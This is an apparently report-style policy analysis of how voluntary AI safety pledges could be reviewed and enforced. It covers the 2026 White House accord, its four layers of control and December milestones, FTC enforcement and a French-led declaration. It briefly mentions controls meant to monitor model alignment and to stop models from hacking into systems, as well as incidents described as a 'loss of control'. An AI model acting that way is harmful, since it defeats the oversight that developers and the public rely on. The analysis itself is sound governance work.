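The Bologna Process still produces reports after more than 25 years, largely because a standing group keeps asking for them. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such group to sustain them after the Biden administration left. A secretariat is easier to carry over to AI pledges than most review features, although deciding who would run it is harder. Its work of collecting reports and tracking dates requires neither secret information nor much technical skill.

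Haydn Belfield has proposed a secretariat for the international AI summits. It could have recorded who met the Seoul deadline, and it would be less exposed to a change of government in one country. But it would depend on governments that disagree about how much to regulate AI, and companies might be slow to give it confidential information.

The American candidates have other weaknesses. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up after the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it first asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. If the 120 days began with the charter, they end on about 12 February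 2027. The task force will be poorly suited to running reviews that should continue for years unless the administration extends it or passes its work to another body.

The signatories have agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. The Forum already exists and knows the subject, but it would have to follow up with its own members when they missed deadlines. It could keep the schedule and share technical lessons while a separate body recorded those misses.

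#### The proposed standards body

Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed something more powerful, an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a 14 September 2026 CNN report recounted by Rubio-Licht. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

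FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, because most firms must join before they can deal with the public, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's rulebook and inspections, but a company that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. To give the body similar power over its members, legislators would have to make membership compulsory or give members some legal advantage.

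The public steps since September have been smaller. TNOnline reports that in December the accord's six signatories agreed to work through the Forum and stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing safety controls. Companies may therefore hire auditors before agreeing on what an audit should cover. Early audits could still show which standards are useful, but two companies' audits may not be comparable.

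### Responses to lapses, and something behind them

Graded steps like the Open Government Partnership's, which end in inactive status, would suit missed AI deadlines because anyone can check whether a date was met. But the partnership's steps depended on other members, who were reluctant to act against the United States. In a group of only six companies, each signatory would have even more reason to avoid offending the others.

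The first steps should therefore happen without a vote. For a late report, the sequence could look like this:

1. The secretariat marks the report as late in a public register the next day.
2. After 14 days, it publishes the company's explanation, or says that it received none.
3. After 45 days, the reviewers publish an assessment based on the information they have.
4. After 90 days, the company appears as inactive until it catches up.

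A company that misses a target should first have to explain why and present a plan, because it may lack staff or have misread an unclear promise. Those explanations become less convincing if it still hasn't met the target by the next review. If a company loosens its pledge, reviewers should keep checking it against the old text for a while. Suspension is an odd final penalty in all three cases because it frees the company from the review it was already avoiding. Something outside the review has to penalize inactive status.

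For nuclear operators that was an insurer and a regulator. AI companies face some of the same pressure. Laws in California, New York and the EU can punish some broken promises about safety frameworks, and courts may add to the pressure. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class action over the breach.

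Such cases come after the harm, but they could make earlier reviews matter more. The Cato Institute argues that an audit would help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident or a blind spot in existing practice. A company that had ignored an auditor's warning would be in a much worse legal position than one that had acted on it. That risk might also lead a company to choose a lenient auditor, so legal backing works best with rules on auditor independence.

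Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems, and clear responsibilities. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei has proposed giving such teams "employee-like access". Neither measure would be enough unless companies also had to respond to the evaluators' findings.

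Buyers could act sooner than Congress. A government department or a bank could require a current review before buying an AI service, much as banks check a customer's country against the FATF's list. This would put little pressure on a company whose model had no good substitute, but the leading developers compete closely for many customers, which gives large buyers some choice.

### Companies that have not signed

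All of these features apply only to companies that accept review. The White House meeting in September included Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and executives from Palantir, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that none of them signed the accord. No Chinese or European developer signed it either. AMD is less relevant because it mainly makes chips, but Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models.

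Future companies may be harder to hold to the accord. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow a standard it had never signed. Courts might come to treat the accord as the normal standard of care and ignoring it as evidence of negligence, but somebody would first have to sue. Smaller companies also have no say in rules that may later bind them. AI Central goes further and argues that the signatories have an interest in turning their existing procedures into law, because some competitors would have to pay to build departments that the signatories already have.

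Both problems would be smaller if a company's duties depended on what its models could do. A start-up with a weak model might only have to report once a year, with audits starting when its models reached an agreed level of capability. It could also vote on the standards from the day it joined. This would make joining early less burdensome, but it would not help with a newcomer that reached the frontier quickly and saw no advantage in joining.

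Reviewers don't need permission to test models that foreign companies have on sale, and they can examine downloadable ones in more detail. These tests would reveal dangerous abilities but little about security or unreleased models. Musk's suggestion of including Chinese developers would go further, but it would probably need support from both governments, because each might suspect that the tests serve the other's industry or intelligence services.

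Companies that don't sign also affect those that do, because signatories' frameworks often allow them to weaken their safeguards when rivals have weaker ones. A conditional pledge, like the one that worked in the Auckland experiment, could name the companies that must accept a restriction before it binds anyone. That would protect signatories from being undercut, but it would also let any named company block the restriction. Conditional pledges therefore suit a few very demanding promises, such as a pause, better than routine testing and reporting.

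### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has some of these features. It says companies training and using frontier models should have four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
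2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

This follows an approach that a Mondaq legal commentary compares to risk management in banks and other regulated industries. Its advantage is that it does not specify technical safeguards, which might soon be out of date. It also sends bad news to directors, who can in principle overrule managers eager to release a product. But the text has no rule for what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

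The 308-word accord ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so the companies did make a promise, although what they promised is vague. AI Central's objection that the text uses "should" throughout is therefore slightly too harsh.

#### The December milestones

The accord had no dates, but officials from the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December 2026. The White House published the dates that evening in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns.

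| Deadline | Milestone | Could an outsider see whether it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
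| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Only if the company says so |

The last milestone is weak because each company only "will aim to have" the committee meet by the January date, according to the statement as quoted by CNA. A company whose directors met in March could still say that it had kept the commitment because it had aimed for January.

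The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an auditor started on 31 December and took 11 weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, it would finish in mid-March, about six weeks after the board committee's target date. The first compliance reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on what the companies' own staff tell the directors. The directors would learn much more from a second committee meeting held after the audit.

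Measured against the seven features, the accord is strongest on the ones that a company can set up by itself.

| Feature | What the accord and the milestones provide | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable promises | Dated steps, such as hiring an auditor | A test of whether controls are "robust" |
| Fixed calendar | Five milestones by the end of January 2027 | A date for finishing audits, and a cycle after that |
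| Publication by default | An announced roadmap | Publication of audit findings |
| Access and independence | An outside auditor for each company | Rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and access |
| Standing secretariat | A temporary task force, and coordination through the Frontier Model Forum | A permanent body with a duty to track progress |
| Graded responses | Nothing | Any agreed step after a missed date |
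| Backing | Existing law, as far as it applies | Penalties or a supervising agency of its own |

#### Who would notice a missed date?

The task force negotiated the dates and could ask each company for proof. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and its members meet the companies anyway. But the administration would then have to embarrass companies whose success it considers vital to competing with China.

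A public warning is more likely to come from the press. Semafor reported the December dates before the White House published them. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) covered a series of overdue government tasks in April, including a review of state AI laws that the Commerce Department was due to publish. Reporters can easily check whether six roadmaps have appeared by New Year's Eve, but they would probably need a leak to learn that an "independent auditor" had seen almost nothing.

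The companies could solve most of this if each published one page in early January with the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the auditor's level of access, and the publication date for the findings. The page could also list which of the four layers existed before 29 September, so that readers could see what the accord changed.

#### Could the Federal Trade Commission act?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably enforce AI pledges, but mainly against a company that misled the public. American law bans deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute notes that commentators expect the FTC to be able to use public commitments such as the accord against companies that break them. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had happened, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case, though it would still have to show that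 the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

Missing a deadline would be harder to punish, because a company could say that it had meant to hire an auditor by 31 December but negotiations took longer than expected. It would also be difficult to prove that controls were not "robust". In a first deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and fines follow if the company disobeys it.

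FTC chair Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). That investigation concerns earlier incidents and began before the signing, so it does not show that the FTC will enforce the accord. Duball noted that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with the misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

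Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he knows first-hand what the companies promised. His involvement could also make him reluctant to declare that an agreement he helped carry out had failed. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he may be more interested in misleading statements than in late paperwork.

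#### Supporters and critics

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company signed the accord, told reporters after the meeting that it was a start, and later called it "a significant positive step" online. The Cato Institute thinks that self-regulation with outside audits can find faults before they do harm and can adapt faster than detailed rules. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs.

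Critics disagree about what is wrong. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that vague duties will let the government use lawsuits or export controls to punish companies it dislikes without having to say which rule they broke.

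AI Central also says that every signatory already had the four layers when it signed, and that the accord calls for less than the companies had publicly demanded that September. Rugaber and colleagues more cautiously write that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The central doubt about the accord is that a company can keep such a promise without changing anything. The December milestones gave the companies until the end of January to set minimum standards, which suggests that the layers were not complete everywhere, though the companies may have picked dates they were sure to meet.

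OpenAI's agreement with its four evaluators is better evidence that the accord had an effect. The company said the work supports its commitments under the accord, and it offered more access than the accord requires. But it was also under pressure from the Hugging Face breach and from regulators, so the accord was at most one of several reasons for the agreement.

### The French-led declaration of November 2026

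An international declaration that France led in November 2026 has some of what the accord lacks. Global News reports that the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain supported it, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Its supporters therefore extend beyond the United States and include at least one large developer that stayed out of the accord.

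The signatories agreed on a common approach to managing risk, on the responsibilities of everyone involved in AI, and on sharing information about serious threats. They plan early-warning systems for major cyber incidents and for cases where people lose control of an AI system. They also promised to work towards a public collection of risk assessments, with sensitive parts removed, in a standard format that lets readers compare models. If they build it, the collection could make reviews considerably easier.

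The declaration is as voluntary as the accord. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to its contents but it would never work without penalties, regulators and "people to do the follow-ups". The accord has dates and promises of an outside audit, while the declaration has more countries and a plan for comparable reports. A company that signed both, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, could put its audit findings into the common format without waiting for either group to create a secretariat.
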